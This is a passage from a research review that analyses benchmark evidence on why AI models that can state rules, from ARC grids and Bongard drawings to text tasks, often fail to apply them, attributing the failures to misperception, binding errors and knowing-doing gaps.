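All three models lost more accuracy when they had to restrict their selection to a region than when they switched from giving a count to giving coordinates. In one published failure, a model found all four odd cells in the grid but did not apply the region restriction, so it selected all four instead of only the two inside the highlighted region.

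In a closer comparison, the count and the coordinates referred to the same region of the same image. After a correct count, Qwen3.6-Plus gave the wrong set of cells 47.3% of the time and GPT-5.5 4.2% of the time. A model can reach the correct count by missing one odd cell and wrongly including another, so a correct count is weak evidence that it identified the right cells.

Regions with no odd cells avoid this problem, because a count of zero allows only one selection. Qwen3.6-Plus failed 81.7% of these cases after correctly answering "zero", which usually means it named cells anyway. It can't have confused the coordinates of cells it had just counted as absent. It may have listed odd cells from the rest of the grid, or it may tend not to give an empty answer when asked for coordinates. The failure rate was 32.3% where the region contained some of the odd cells and 21.3% where it contained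 all of them.

### Telling binding errors from misread images

A model can mislabel an image because it misreads what the image shows. It can also have the right facts and the right rule but fail to connect them, which is a binding error. These two explanations predict different results when researchers improve only one part of the process.

Zhang and colleagues trained two closely related models to read Sokoban boards. In the Thinking model, they trained only the vision encoder and projector, leaving the language model unchanged.

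| Model and training | Position of a cell, from an image | Outcome of a move, from an image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, before training | 23.3% | 50.0% |
| The same, trained to read boards | 90.8% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, before training | 11.2% | 20.7% |
| The same, trained to read boards | 100.0% | 20.7% |
| The same, trained to read boards and predict moves | 100.0% | 84.3% |

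Most of the Thinking model's errors disappeared when it read the boards better, so it had mainly been applying the rules to misread boards. The Instruct model learned to locate cells perfectly but still predicted moves at chance level. It could already give the outcome when someone described the two relevant cells, so its remaining problem was connecting the rules to the board. Two models with the same architecture can fail the same task for different reasons, and their wrong answers alone wouldn't show which.

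STEMBIND could separate the explanations better by including a question about the option that a model chose. If GPT-5.4 works out that the answer needs 27 faces but chooses option C, which has 40, the next question could be how many faces C has. An answer of 27 would mean that the model misread the option, while an answer of 40 would mean that it read the option correctly but failed to connect the count to the requirement.

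Binding failures explain errors on some of Bongard's problems more plausibly than on others. They can hardly explain Gemini 2.0 Flash's errors on problem 6, because its drawings are plain triangles and quadrilaterals that give the model almost nothing to connect.

Problem 55 is a better candidate, because most of the models seem to have judged "left" from the wrong point of view. To test this, researchers could ask each model where the circle is in the picture and which way the cavity opens. A model that answers both correctly but still mislabels the image is failing to connect the rule to facts it already has.

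## Applying a rule by producing an answer instead of choosing a label

Most of the tests so far required a short answer, such as a label, an option or a count. In ARC puzzles, the solver has to produce a whole coloured grid, and one wrong cell makes the answer wrong. If a model got each cell right 99% of the time, with independent errors, it would complete a ten-by-ten grid correctly about 37% of the time.

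The model also has to work out the size of the output, copy the parts that the rule doesn't change, and write everything in the requested format. It has no options to compare. *MORFES* (2026) makes the same distinction for Greek word forms, in that a model can recognise a correct form among alternatives even if it couldn't have produced it.

A whole grid is hard to guess, but some puzzles have only a few plausible outputs, so a model can occasionally produce the correct grid from a wrong rule.

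### Right rules and wrong grids in ConceptARC

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models for both a rule and a grid. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 ARC-style tasks designed to be easy for people, with 30 tasks for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside".

In the text version, the models saw each grid as a block of digits that stood for colours. In the image version, they saw coloured grids but still had to write their output in digits. In some runs, they could also write and run Python code. The table gives the share of correct grids at medium reasoning effort, with one attempt per task.

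| Model | Text | Text and Python | Images | Images and Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |

People, who saw images and drew their answers in an editor, got 73.0% right.

Beger and colleagues then sorted the rules by hand. An "intended" rule captures the puzzle designer's idea, an "unintended" rule fits the examples for some other reason, and an "incorrect" rule doesn't fit them. In one puzzle, Claude stated the intended rule, which was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by the digit for their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted every example but gave the wrong grid for the new input.

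With images and Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the tasks but produced a correct grid for only 29.2%. The difference between those two numbers understates the gap, because some correct grids came with unintended or incorrect rules. The published percentages allow a paired count for the runs with Python:

| Model and input | Intended rules | Of these, with a wrong grid | Conditional failure rate |
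|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 275 | 11 | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 221 | 11 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 276 | 64 | 23% |
| o3, images | 192 | 94 | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 69 | 50 | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 113 | 91 | 81% |

With text input, o3 and Gemini rarely failed to apply an intended rule. With images, o3 failed about half the time and Gemini about four times out of five. This difference is more striking because the models probably found rules from images for tasks that were among the easier ones.

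Python helped o3 apply rules more than it helped o3 find them. Without Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 146 of the image tasks but got the grid wrong for 131 of those, or 90%. With Python, the share of tasks for which it stated the intended rule rose from 30% to 40%, while the share for which it produced the correct grid rose from 6% to 29%. The models often used computer vision libraries, which partly made up for their trouble recognising the size of the grid.

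Some of Claude's failures with text were only formatting errors. If Beger and colleagues had accepted correct grids in other formats, Claude would have had about 20 more correct answers. Even if Claude had stated the intended rule for all 20, it would still have failed on 44 of the 276, or 16%.

Few of o3's wrong grids in the text version came from misapplying an intended rule. Only 9.4% came with such a rule, compared with 27.6% in the image version. Another 52.1% of the wrong text grids came with an unintended rule, like the one Gemini used for the top and bottom objects. In those cases, o3 may have applied its rule correctly, but the rule was wrong.

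o3 also gave an unintended or incorrect rule with about 27% of its correct text grids, while people did so with about 7% of their correct grids. In one puzzle, the only plausible outputs were a line at the top or a line on the right, so a wrong rule would still produce the correct grid about half the time.

Classifying the rules required judgement. Four annotators who independently labelled the same 192 rules agreed 84.8% of the time on average, so the counts in the table are approximate. No human conditional failure rate is available for comparison, because the original ConceptARC study collected rules only from people who had produced a correct grid.

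The size of the output also seems to matter. In the "count" tasks, where the answer is often a single row or column, o3 with text and Python got 80% right, compared with 61% for people. In the "clean up" tasks, where the solver removes stray cells and reproduces the rest of the grid, o3 got only 46.7% right, compared with 89% for people. People apparently had a button that copied the input grid, which would have saved them most of that work. But the button can't fully explain the gap, because the models also relied on unintended rules unusually often in these tasks.

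### How a grid can match its rule and still be wrong

Beger and colleagues also checked whether each grid followed from the rule the model had written. It did in over 90% of the cases they examined, whether or not the grid was correct. For o3 with images and Python, the figure was 97.4%.

This is surprising, since the same model got about half of its grids wrong after stating an intended rule. The explanation is that a rule could count as a match even if the grid was incorrect. A researcher judged whether the rule described the transformation shown in the output grid, and the team discussed unclear cases.

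Suppose the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects, and the model misreads a grid of ten columns as having nine. It removes the correct two objects but returns a grid that is one column too narrow, so the answer is wrong even though it follows the rule.

The researchers separately recorded visual errors, which seemed to come at least partly from misreading the image. Common examples were a wrong grid size, an object slightly out of place, and a colour translated into the wrong digit.

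| Model, with images and Python | Grid matched the rule | Visual error |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.4% | 49.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.6% | 59.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.6% | 77.3% |

These percentages exclude missing or malformed grids and missing or unclear rules. They suggest that the models usually applied the right kind of operation to a misread grid. Such mistakes are less like binding errors than like the errors in seeing described earlier.

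However, the researchers inferred the visual errors from the finished answers. An object one cell out of place could result from misreading the input or from a slip while writing the output. Asking each model to copy the input grid before transforming it would help separate the two. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from models' written reasoning on three other sets of puzzles, including Bongard-LOGO, tracing about 80% of the failures to perception errors.

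The high rate of matches may also depend on the format. The models gave the rule and then the grid in a single answer, so the rule was part of the input when they wrote the grid. In the Bongard experiment by Wüst and colleagues, the models stated rules and classified drawings in separate tasks. A match also doesn't prove that the rule produced the grid, because the model may have worked out the grid while reasoning and then described what it had done.

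Separate conversations do lead to contradictions. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested five 2026 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the 400 training puzzles of the original ARC. For each puzzle, a model had to do five things, each in a new conversation:

- write a Python program that carries out the rule
- judge whether five pairs of grids follow the rule
- produce a new pair that follows it
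- repair a pair that breaks it
- work out a possible input from an output

The program is a strict way to state the rule, because the researchers could run it on many new grids. They found that models often gave answers that contradicted their own program, even when the program was correct.

The models produced the correct output grid for 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual ARC format, but passed all five tests for only 21% to 58%. Part of that drop comes from requiring success on all five tests. Answers also vary from run to run. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both sets. Some contradictions between conversations may therefore come from this variation rather than from difficulty applying a rule.

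### The same rule with text and with images

The image version of ConceptARC makes both finding the rule and applying it harder, because the model has to do both from images. Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025) separated these steps in *Think Visually, Reason Textually*. They had each model derive a rule from images of the example grids, then apply it with the grids given either as text or as images. The table gives the share of ARC's 400 evaluation puzzles solved with each format.

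| Model | Rule applied with text grids | Rule applied with image grids |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 45.5% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.75% | 23.75% |
| GPT-4o | 13.5% | 6.25% |

The rules were the same in both columns, so differences in the rules can't explain the drop. The models had trouble locating single cells in large grids, and might confuse the cell in row 5, column 7 with one of its neighbours.

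Images did not make it harder to find the rule. When o4-mini applied its rules to text grids, it solved 45.5% of the puzzles with rules it had derived from images and 42.5% with rules it had derived from text. This gain is small, but it contrasts with the large loss when the model applied rules to images. A model can apparently get enough from an image to describe the pattern, but not the cell-by-cell detail needed to reproduce it.

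Newer models still have this difficulty. *TwinICL* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B performed differently on text and images even when they had the correct rule, so the difference does not come only from having to infer the rule.

Part of text's advantage over images may come from familiarity, however, because models have probably seen many ARC grids written as digits. When Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with arbitrary symbols, GPT-5.2's accuracy on ARC's public evaluation set fell from about 79% to 65%, averaged over two runs.

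The strongest models can now also produce exact output from images. GPT-5.5 passed 92.2% of Wang and colleagues' counting and selection tasks, where a selection had to include every correct cell and no others. Those answers are short lists of coordinates, which are much easier to write than a full grid.

### One rule, ten new grids

A single test grid can't show whether a model applies a rule reliably. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles for the same 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids. The models received everything as text, so they could not misread an image.

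Qwen3.5-27B was the best of the eight open models tested, with 63.5% of the test grids correct. It got at least one grid right in 93.2% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.2%, so in 70% of the puzzles it produced some correct grids and some wrong ones for the same rule.

The model did not have to state the rule in those puzzles, so it is unclear whether it knew the rule and applied it carelessly or had a rule that worked for only some of the grids. For example, a rule about the largest object and a rule about the leftmost object give the same output whenever the largest object is also the leftmost.

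A further experiment supports this second explanation. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small, 18-million-parameter network on the puzzles' examples. It got all ten test grids right in 2% of the puzzles when trained on three examples per puzzle, and in 58.3% when trained on 24. For that network, at least, much of the inconsistency came from having too few examples to learn the full rule. The same may not be true of Qwen3.5-27B, which had not trained on these puzzles and had to work out each rule from the prompt.

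### When building is easier than explaining

Xu and colleagues found that GPT-6-Sol was much better at writing programs that draw scenes for a given rule than at explaining the rule behind twelve pictures, which looks like the reverse of the usual gap.

| GPT-6-Sol | Familiar rules | New combinations of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right rule | 68.81% | 84.09% |
| Explained the rule correctly | 21.32% | 5.31% |
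| Built scenes that satisfied a given rule | 85.41% | 83.40% |

"Familiar" and "new" refer to what four smaller models in the same study were trained on. GPT-6-Sol had no special training on either set. The new combinations join two conditions, such as more outlined than filled objects and a filled object above an outlined one. A model writing an explanation has to state both conditions itself, whereas a model choosing from a list can read them there.

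The scene score is more lenient than ARC grid scoring. Xu and colleagues ran each program five times, and each run produced six scenes that should satisfy the rule and six that should break it. The score is the share of scenes that came out as intended, or zero if the program didn't run. A program that ran but ignored the rule would therefore score about 50%.

For the new combinations, GPT-6-Sol wrote only 24 programs, of which 22 ran. About 91% of the scenes from those 22 were correct, far above 50%. GPT-6-Sol can therefore turn most written rules into scenes, but the task doesn't test whether it can apply the rules to pictures.

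The 5.31% figure is less certain. Qwen3.5-2B, a small model with 2 billion parameters, judged the explanations and agreed with human graders 94% of the time on a sample of 400. But if only 5.31% of the explanations were truly correct, a judge that rejected every one of them would agree with the graders about 95% of the time. The agreement rate is therefore weak evidence of how often the judge rejected good explanations. Such errors probably would not account for a gap as large as the one between 84.09% and 5.31%, since some of that gap comes from the help that a list provides.

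Xu and colleagues also had UniLIP, a 3-billion-parameter model they had trained on both tasks, write a rule for the twelve pictures and then build scenes from its own rule. For comparison, it also built scenes from the correct rule.

| Rule given to UniLIP | Familiar rules: programs that ran | Familiar rules: scene score | New combinations: programs that ran | New combinations: scene score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
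| Correct rule | 88.70% | 79.37% | 79.20% | 50.09% |
| Its own rule | 69.50% | 38.69% | 42.60% | 21.20% |

Dividing the scene score by the share of programs that ran gives the accuracy of the working programs. For new combinations, this accuracy was about 63% with the correct rule and 50% with UniLIP's own rule, no better than a program that ignores the rule would score. UniLIP's main problem with new combinations was finding the rule, although it also had trouble building scenes from combinations it had been given.

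Training UniLIP either to explain rules or to write scene programs had little effect on the other ability. Before training, it scored 4.78% on explanations and 2.91% on scenes for familiar rules. Training only on recognising and explaining rules raised the explanation score to 24.80% but left the scene score at 2.91%. Training only on writing programs raised the scene score to 68.76%, while the explanation score was 5.40%. Few of UniLIP's programs ran before it learned to write scene programs, so the low scene score mostly reflects unfamiliarity with the programming task and doesn't show that UniLIP understood rules but couldn't use them.

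### Rules taught through pictures

RuleForge gives the rule in writing, but many practical rules come in diagrams, manuals or examples. *MMCL-Bench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 102 tasks with such rules. Each task gives the model teaching material containing a rule or procedure, often invented or altered for the test, and a new image or video to apply it to. The tasks include board games with changed rules, assembly manuals, and videos in which the model has to discover a pattern.

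A written answer passes only if it meets all of a task's criteria. The best model, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning, passed 26.5% of the tasks but met 76.6% of the criteria. When it worked as an agent, which allowed more rechecking, it passed 31.4% of the tasks. Chen and colleagues report no human scores, so it isn't clear how many tasks a careful person would pass.

The 76.6% also overstates how well the model applied the rules, because many criteria evidently don't depend on them. On a subset of 24 tasks, GPT-5.4 met 41.4% of the criteria without the teaching material, although it passed none of the tasks.

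The same 24 tasks give some idea of where the model went wrong, because Chen and colleagues could describe their pictures accurately in text.

| What GPT-5.4 received | Tasks passed | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| The original material | 9 of 24 | 79.3% |
| The original material and a description of the new case | 15 of 24 | 85.0% |
| The original material and descriptions of both parts | 18 of 24 | 89.3% |
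| Descriptions only | 18 of 24 | 87.1% |

Describing the new case in words added six passes, so the failures often came from misreading the case. Describing the teaching material as well added three more. But the descriptions were cleaner than the originals and may have drawn attention to the details that mattered, which would make perception seem more important than it was.

The model still failed six tasks when everything was in text. Some required many updates in a row, such as repeatedly selecting an item and excluding those already used. In these tasks, one wrong update spoils every later step. A few were near misses that may have failed only because the criteria were worded strictly.

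Chen and colleagues also sorted the failed answers by type with a model's help, and an answer could have more than one type. On the tasks with explicit rule systems, 36.7% of GPT-5.4's failures involved misreading the visual evidence and 26.7% faulty reasoning. In 40.0%, GPT-5.4 had mostly worked out the solution but left something out of the answer, such as a required exception, or didn't follow the requested structure closely enough. A test requiring only a label would have missed most errors of this last type.

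## Knowing and doing in text-only models

A model that works only with text has no image to misread. If it still states a rule correctly and then applies it wrongly, part of the visual gap may come from the language model and not from seeing. Researchers have reported many such failures, some of them under the name "knowing-doing gap". They fall into three kinds:

| Kind of gap | What the model gets right | What it gets wrong |
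|---|---|---|
| Definition against use | It explains that a haiku has lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables | It writes a haiku with the wrong number of syllables |
| Procedure against execution | It gives the steps for sorting a list | It makes a mistake while carrying them out |
| Judgement against choice | It works out that option B is best | It picks option A |

A model can have one of these gaps without the others, so evidence for one says little about the rest.

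### Correct definitions and wrong examples

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues tested whether seven models could use concepts they could define. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The 32 concepts came from literature, game theory and psychology, and included the haiku, the Nash equilibrium and the sunk cost fallacy.

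Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a short exam works for people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will give that definition and then write haikus with the same mistake. They call a set of questions a "keystone" if a person could answer all of them correctly only by understanding the concept. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the keystone questions correctly but still gets the concept wrong elsewhere. In their main test, the keystone was just the definition.

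The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to use each concept in three ways:

- classify an example as a true or false instance
- generate a new example that met some extra conditions
- edit an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one

The potemkin rate is the share of these questions a model got wrong after defining the concept correctly. For classification, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled this share, so a model that guesses between "yes" and "no", and is wrong half the time, scores 1.

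Suppose a model defines slant rhyme correctly and then judges ten pairs of words, five of which are slant rhymes. If it gets three wrong, its error rate is 30% and its potemkin rate is 0.60. The potemkin rate is 1 − k, where k = 2a − 1 is accuracy a corrected for guessing. Here a is 0.70, so k is 0.40.

| Model | Classification, published rate | Classification, wrong answers | Generation, wrong answers | Editing, wrong answers |
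|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | 0.55 | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the classification error rates, so the 40% figures for generation and editing are ordinary error rates. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling makes the numbers look bigger, but it wrongly halves the rates for all three tasks, which puts generation and editing at about 20%.

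One of the post's stronger objections is that students often memorise a definition without being able to use it, so a correct definition is weak evidence of understanding in people too. Mancoridis and colleagues partly answered this by also requiring several correct classifications before they counted a concept as understood. With this stricter requirement, the models did only modestly better on the remaining questions.

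The study also has no human scores. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but a few examples can't show how often people would fail. The post's author doubts that people would fail 20% to 30% of the time. That doubt seems reasonable for haikus but less clearly so for psychological biases. The bias examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists, so a model that disagreed with it wasn't necessarily misusing the concept.

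The generation task may also have been harder than it sounds. For example, a model might have to illustrate a literary technique in a text about friendship that uses dialogue and contains the word "gravity". It could understand the technique but miss one of the other conditions.

Even in text, a model may fail to detect the property that matters. Tokens don't directly represent how a word sounds, so rhymes and syllables could be hard for a language model in roughly the way that corners are hard for a VLM. This doesn't fully explain the best-known example, in which GPT-4o correctly described an ABAB rhyme scheme, produced a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised, when asked, that it didn't.

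Mancoridis and colleagues tested this kind of contradiction separately by having a model write an example or a non-example of a concept, then judge its own text in a new conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 30%, and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, in only 2%. DeepSeek-R1 still failed more than half of the editing questions, so a model can be consistent and still use a concept wrongly.

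### Correct procedures and faulty execution

In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, the best-known early study of rule application in language models, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a few examples and asked it to propose rules. A program applied each rule to the examples, and GPT-4 revised the best rule if it failed on any of them.

In MiniSCAN, the solver translates made-up words into sequences of colours. "Dax" might stand for red, while other words determine how the colours combine. With up to three rounds and five proposed rules per round, GPT-4's rules solved 85% of the tasks when a program applied them, but almost none when GPT-4 applied them itself.

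A task counted as solved only if GPT-4 got every new example right, much like the all-images criterion, so it could have gotten many examples right despite the drop. When it answered directly, without writing a rule, it got 61.7% of the MiniSCAN examples right but solved none of the tasks.

The gap was much smaller for rules about lists of numbers, such as "remove the last item". GPT-4 solved 52.0% of the list tasks when it checked and applied all the rules itself, against 61.2% with the program. Some of that difference may have come from GPT-4's checking leaving it with worse rules, rather than from mistakes in applying them. A model has to apply MiniSCAN rules to their own results several times, which gives it many more chances to make a mistake.

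The MiniSCAN result is a clear example of the gap between stating a procedure and carrying it out, since most of GPT-4's rules worked when a program ran them.

Later models apply rules far better. In the text version of ConceptARC, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely failed to apply an intended rule, although they could run Python to help. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), GPT-6.1 made no mistakes in 1,200 cases where it had to apply four rules in a fixed order to facts in the prompt. This is easier than applying a MiniSCAN grammar, as the 2023 test required, but the result still suggests that GPT-4's trouble with its own rules is a poor guide to current models.

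### Reading facts and combining them

Li and colleagues mainly studied "System One" models, which choose among supplied options in a single pass. These models are fast and cheap to run, and developers use them to pick an agent's next action. They write no reasoning, so when one picks wrongly, developers can't tell from its output whether it misread the situation or misused what it read.

To separate knowing from doing, Li and colleagues generated 1,200 situations from a simulated household and a customer service desk. Each prompt had a log of events, nine possible actions and four numbered rules, with an instruction to apply the first rule whose condition held. If none did, a default action applied. To take an invented example, one rule might be "if the parcel arrived damaged, send a replacement" and the next "if the customer is outside the return period, refuse a refund". Each log established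 eight yes-or-no facts. The rules depended on four of them, and the other four were distractors.

In separate requests, the models answered questions about single facts. The models in the table were 97% to 100% accurate on the four facts that mattered. The table shows how often they then chose the correct action.

| Model | Log only | Log and the four relevant facts | Log and four irrelevant facts | All eight facts, no log |
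|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 79.1% | 97.4% | 75.1% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.7% | 96.7% | 70.5% | 99.4% |
| OpenAI Decisions | 79.2% | 96.4% | 75.7% | 100.0% |

These models could read each fact and could apply the rules to a list of facts, but they lost about 20 points when they had to do both at once. Adding the relevant facts to the log nearly closed the gap. Adding irrelevant facts in the same form made the models perform worse, so the improvement didn't come from longer prompts.

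The models also already had the relevant facts. When Li and colleagues added JEV's own earlier answers to the prompt instead of the correct ones, its accuracy rose to 96.8%. JEV evidently had trouble combining facts from different parts of the log. Moving the decisive events to the end of the log raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points, while rewording them made almost no difference.

JEV never applied a rule whose condition was false. In 125 of its 251 errors, it skipped a rule that applied and used a later one that also applied. In another 103, it responded to a true fact that the rules didn't mention, and in the remaining 23 it took the default action.

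Gemma-4-31B showed no such gap. It chose correctly 99.1% of the time from the log alone, also without written reasoning. GPT-6.1, which did reason before answering, got 92.8% right. It had all four relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors, so its remaining problem was mostly misreading. The 20-point loss is therefore a weakness of particular models rather than of language models in general.

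Supplying correct facts also helped less outside these generated cases. On 2,783 situations from existing tests of household tasks, customer service, web browsing and other work, it raised accuracy by at most about 7 points for all but two of the systems. On the household tasks, relevant facts raised JEV's accuracy by 5.3 points, while stating the next subgoal, such as "fetch the cup", raised it by 16.3. Those tasks had no list of rules that settled the answer, so the model also had to work out what to do next.

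Across the full set of existing tests, 85% of the GPT-6.1 actions marked wrong followed correct answers about every fact. This figure overstates the gap between knowing and doing, because many of those actions weren't mistakes. In a set of text-based cooking games, 96% of them were as good as the official answer.

### Correct judgements and different choices

Tests in which models play games made the gap between judgement and choice widely known. In *BALROG*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) tested language models on six games, including NetHack, a dungeon game. The models often left the dungeon soon after starting, which ends the game at once. When asked in a separate conversation, they correctly answered that leaving would be fatal. They also often died from eating rotten food, although they could say it was dangerous.

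Paglieri and colleagues call this a knowing-doing gap. But a model can know that rotten food can kill and still not recognise, hundreds of moves into a game, that the food in hand is rotten. The models may have failed to connect what they knew to the situation, which would be closer to a binding error than to choosing against their own judgement.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, removed most of this ambiguity with a simpler game. The model chooses among several coloured buttons, each of which gives a random reward around its own hidden average, and has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible. This is a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem about when to try something new and when to stick with what has worked.

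A common solution is the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm. In its usual form, it gives each button the value

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of presses so far and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. The player then presses the button with the highest value. The second term is a bonus for buttons with few presses. It is unlimited for a button nobody has tried, so the algorithm tries every button once before it repeats any.

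Schmied and colleagues told Google's Gemma 2 27B to write out the algorithm, calculate the values and act on them. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of them, it made the "greedy" choice, pressing the button with the highest value among those it had already tried.

That is a conditional failure rate of 79%, far above the rates for definitions. The exact figure is a little uncertain, because the study's introduction gives 64% for the greedy choices, and the failure rate would be about 76% if the 21% is a share of all decisions.

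By this definition, a greedy choice can be wrong only when the best button is one the model hasn't tried. Gemma's main problem was therefore exploration. When Schmied and colleagues started it off with one try of every button, it performed nearly as well as the UCB algorithm. It could choose well between known rewards, but it tended not to give up a known reward for an unknown one, even when it had calculated that the untried button was the better choice.

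The researchers also trained the smaller Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. The models wrote out their reasoning, pressed a button and learned from the reward. With ten buttons, the share that the 2B model tried rose by 12 percentage points as a result of this training. An extra reward for trying new buttons raised the share from about 50% to 70%. The trained models explored better, but these results don't measure how often they acted on a correct calculation.

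In *PaperGuide*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in small models that search scientific papers. A model may work out that the answer is probably in a different section and then repeat the same search. They trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to write a plan first, and rewarded the plan as well as the answer. This made the models more efficient without reducing their accuracy, but the result doesn't show how often the models acted on correct reasoning.

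Newer and larger models show the gap between knowing and doing in milder forms. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had four models manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks and explain each week's order in writing. The models detected 84% to 88% of hidden problems, such as a blocked port or a failing supplier, usually in the week they began.

The quality of the models' orders varied much more. On a scale where 0 is a simple rule that ignores all warning signs and 1 is a program that uses the same information carefully, GPT-5.4 scored 0.62 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.49. Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored −0.13 and −0.23, so they would have done better by following the simple rule. In one run, Claude correctly noted that the port was congested, but then counted 104 units in transit as a reason not to order more, even though the congestion was delaying them.

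The models ran out of stock in 24% to 34% of the weeks when they had correctly named a problem. This overstates the gap between judgement and choice, because they ran out less often in the weeks when they had missed a problem. Severe problems are easier to notice and harder to prevent. A model can also name a problem without knowing how much to order, so these failures are weaker evidence of the gap than the bandit results.

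The gap between knowing and doing was small on cancer treatment questions. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) found that models mentioned the correct next step in their reasoning but didn't choose it in 3.1% to 9.1% of cases. In some of these cases, the model listed the right treatment among several acceptable ones and then asked for more information. Mentioning an option is weaker than judging it best, so these figures may overstate the gap.

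Written reasoning seems to help models act on their judgements. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compared how often models recognised that a task needed an external tool with how often they used one. Correct judgements without the matching action outnumbered the reverse by 42.58 percentage points in the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B and by 1.96 points in the reasoning version. However, each figure equals the difference between the two overall accuracies, so mismatches in opposite directions cancel out. As with the invented Models A and B, the difference can be small even when there are many mismatches in both directions.

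### Which parts of the visual gap this can explain

The text results show that models can state a rule and fail to apply it even without images. The closest match to the Bongard results is the gap between defining a concept and using it. In problem 18, o1 named the neck and then misclassified half of the drawings, which is similar to defining slant rhyme and then misjudging the examples. The match isn't exact, because a model can recall a definition from its training text, whereas o1 had to find the rule in the drawings unless it had memorised the solution.

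Faulty execution can explain errors in long answers, such as a full ARC grid or a game position after many updates. It can't easily explain a wrong label for a single drawing, since telling a triangle from a quadrilateral takes very few steps.

Li and colleagues' finding that models have trouble with scattered facts fits the visual puzzles with many parts, where the solver has to connect a rule to the right place and option. It may also explain why the models in STEMBIND weren't helped by a full description of the picture but were helped by information about how the rule lined up with the candidate places. Similarly, the models in the text experiment improved when given the facts the rules needed and got worse when given other facts. A Bongard drawing shown alone with its rule has far fewer facts to combine, so this trouble should cause few errors there.

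The gap between judgement and choice is the least relevant to the drawings. In the bandit game, a known reward competed with the better option, but in the classification task neither label was more rewarding. GPT-4o answered "clockwise" for every spiral, but there is no evidence that it had judged the directions correctly, so its answers don't show a preference overriding a judgement.

None of these gaps explains why the same models do so much worse with images. In ConceptARC, after finding the intended rule, o3 failed to apply it about twelve times as often with images as with text, and Claude Sonnet 4 about three times as often. The failure rates with text may measure the part of the gap that doesn't depend on images, but the estimate is rough because the models found the intended rule for different puzzles in the two formats.

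## Is the rule inferred from the whole set and never run on each image?

Misread drawings and binding errors can explain why a model mislabels a drawing, but not how the same model found the right rule. To explain these Type III problems, where a model knew the rule but still misclassified a drawing, Wüst and colleagues suggest that models might infer the most likely rule from the set as a whole, "without actually executing these rules for each image". They argue that a model that had reasoned from its rule should also have classified the single images correctly, but they didn't test this explanation.

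Inferring the rule from the whole set can explain how the model found the rule despite its weakness at classifying single drawings, but it doesn't explain that weakness. The classification task supplied the rule and a single drawing, so the model had to apply the rule to that drawing. A model that skipped this step while solving the puzzle might still do it well when asked, so the wrong labels need a separate cause, such as misreading the drawing.

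Models sometimes follow the rules they state. On ConceptARC, over 90% of the grids that Beger and colleagues examined followed the rule the model had just written.

### Three ways to find a rule without checking it carefully

A model might infer the rule from a general impression of the whole set. A sheet of plain outlines with three or four corners looks like a page from a geometry book, so the model could answer "triangles and quadrilaterals" without counting any corners. Reciting a memorised solution is an extreme case of this.

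The model might instead read every drawing, but unreliably, and still find the right rule because the twelve readings together favour it.

Or the model might find the rule by elimination. If only one rule on a list mentions spirals and the sheet is full of spirals, the model can reject the others without determining which way any spiral turns. Without a list, it has to generate the candidate rules itself.

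Only the general impression fully fits the idea that the model never applies the rule to each image. With elimination, the model may check some rules against some drawings, and with pooling, it checks every drawing, but badly.

### How weak readings can identify the right rule

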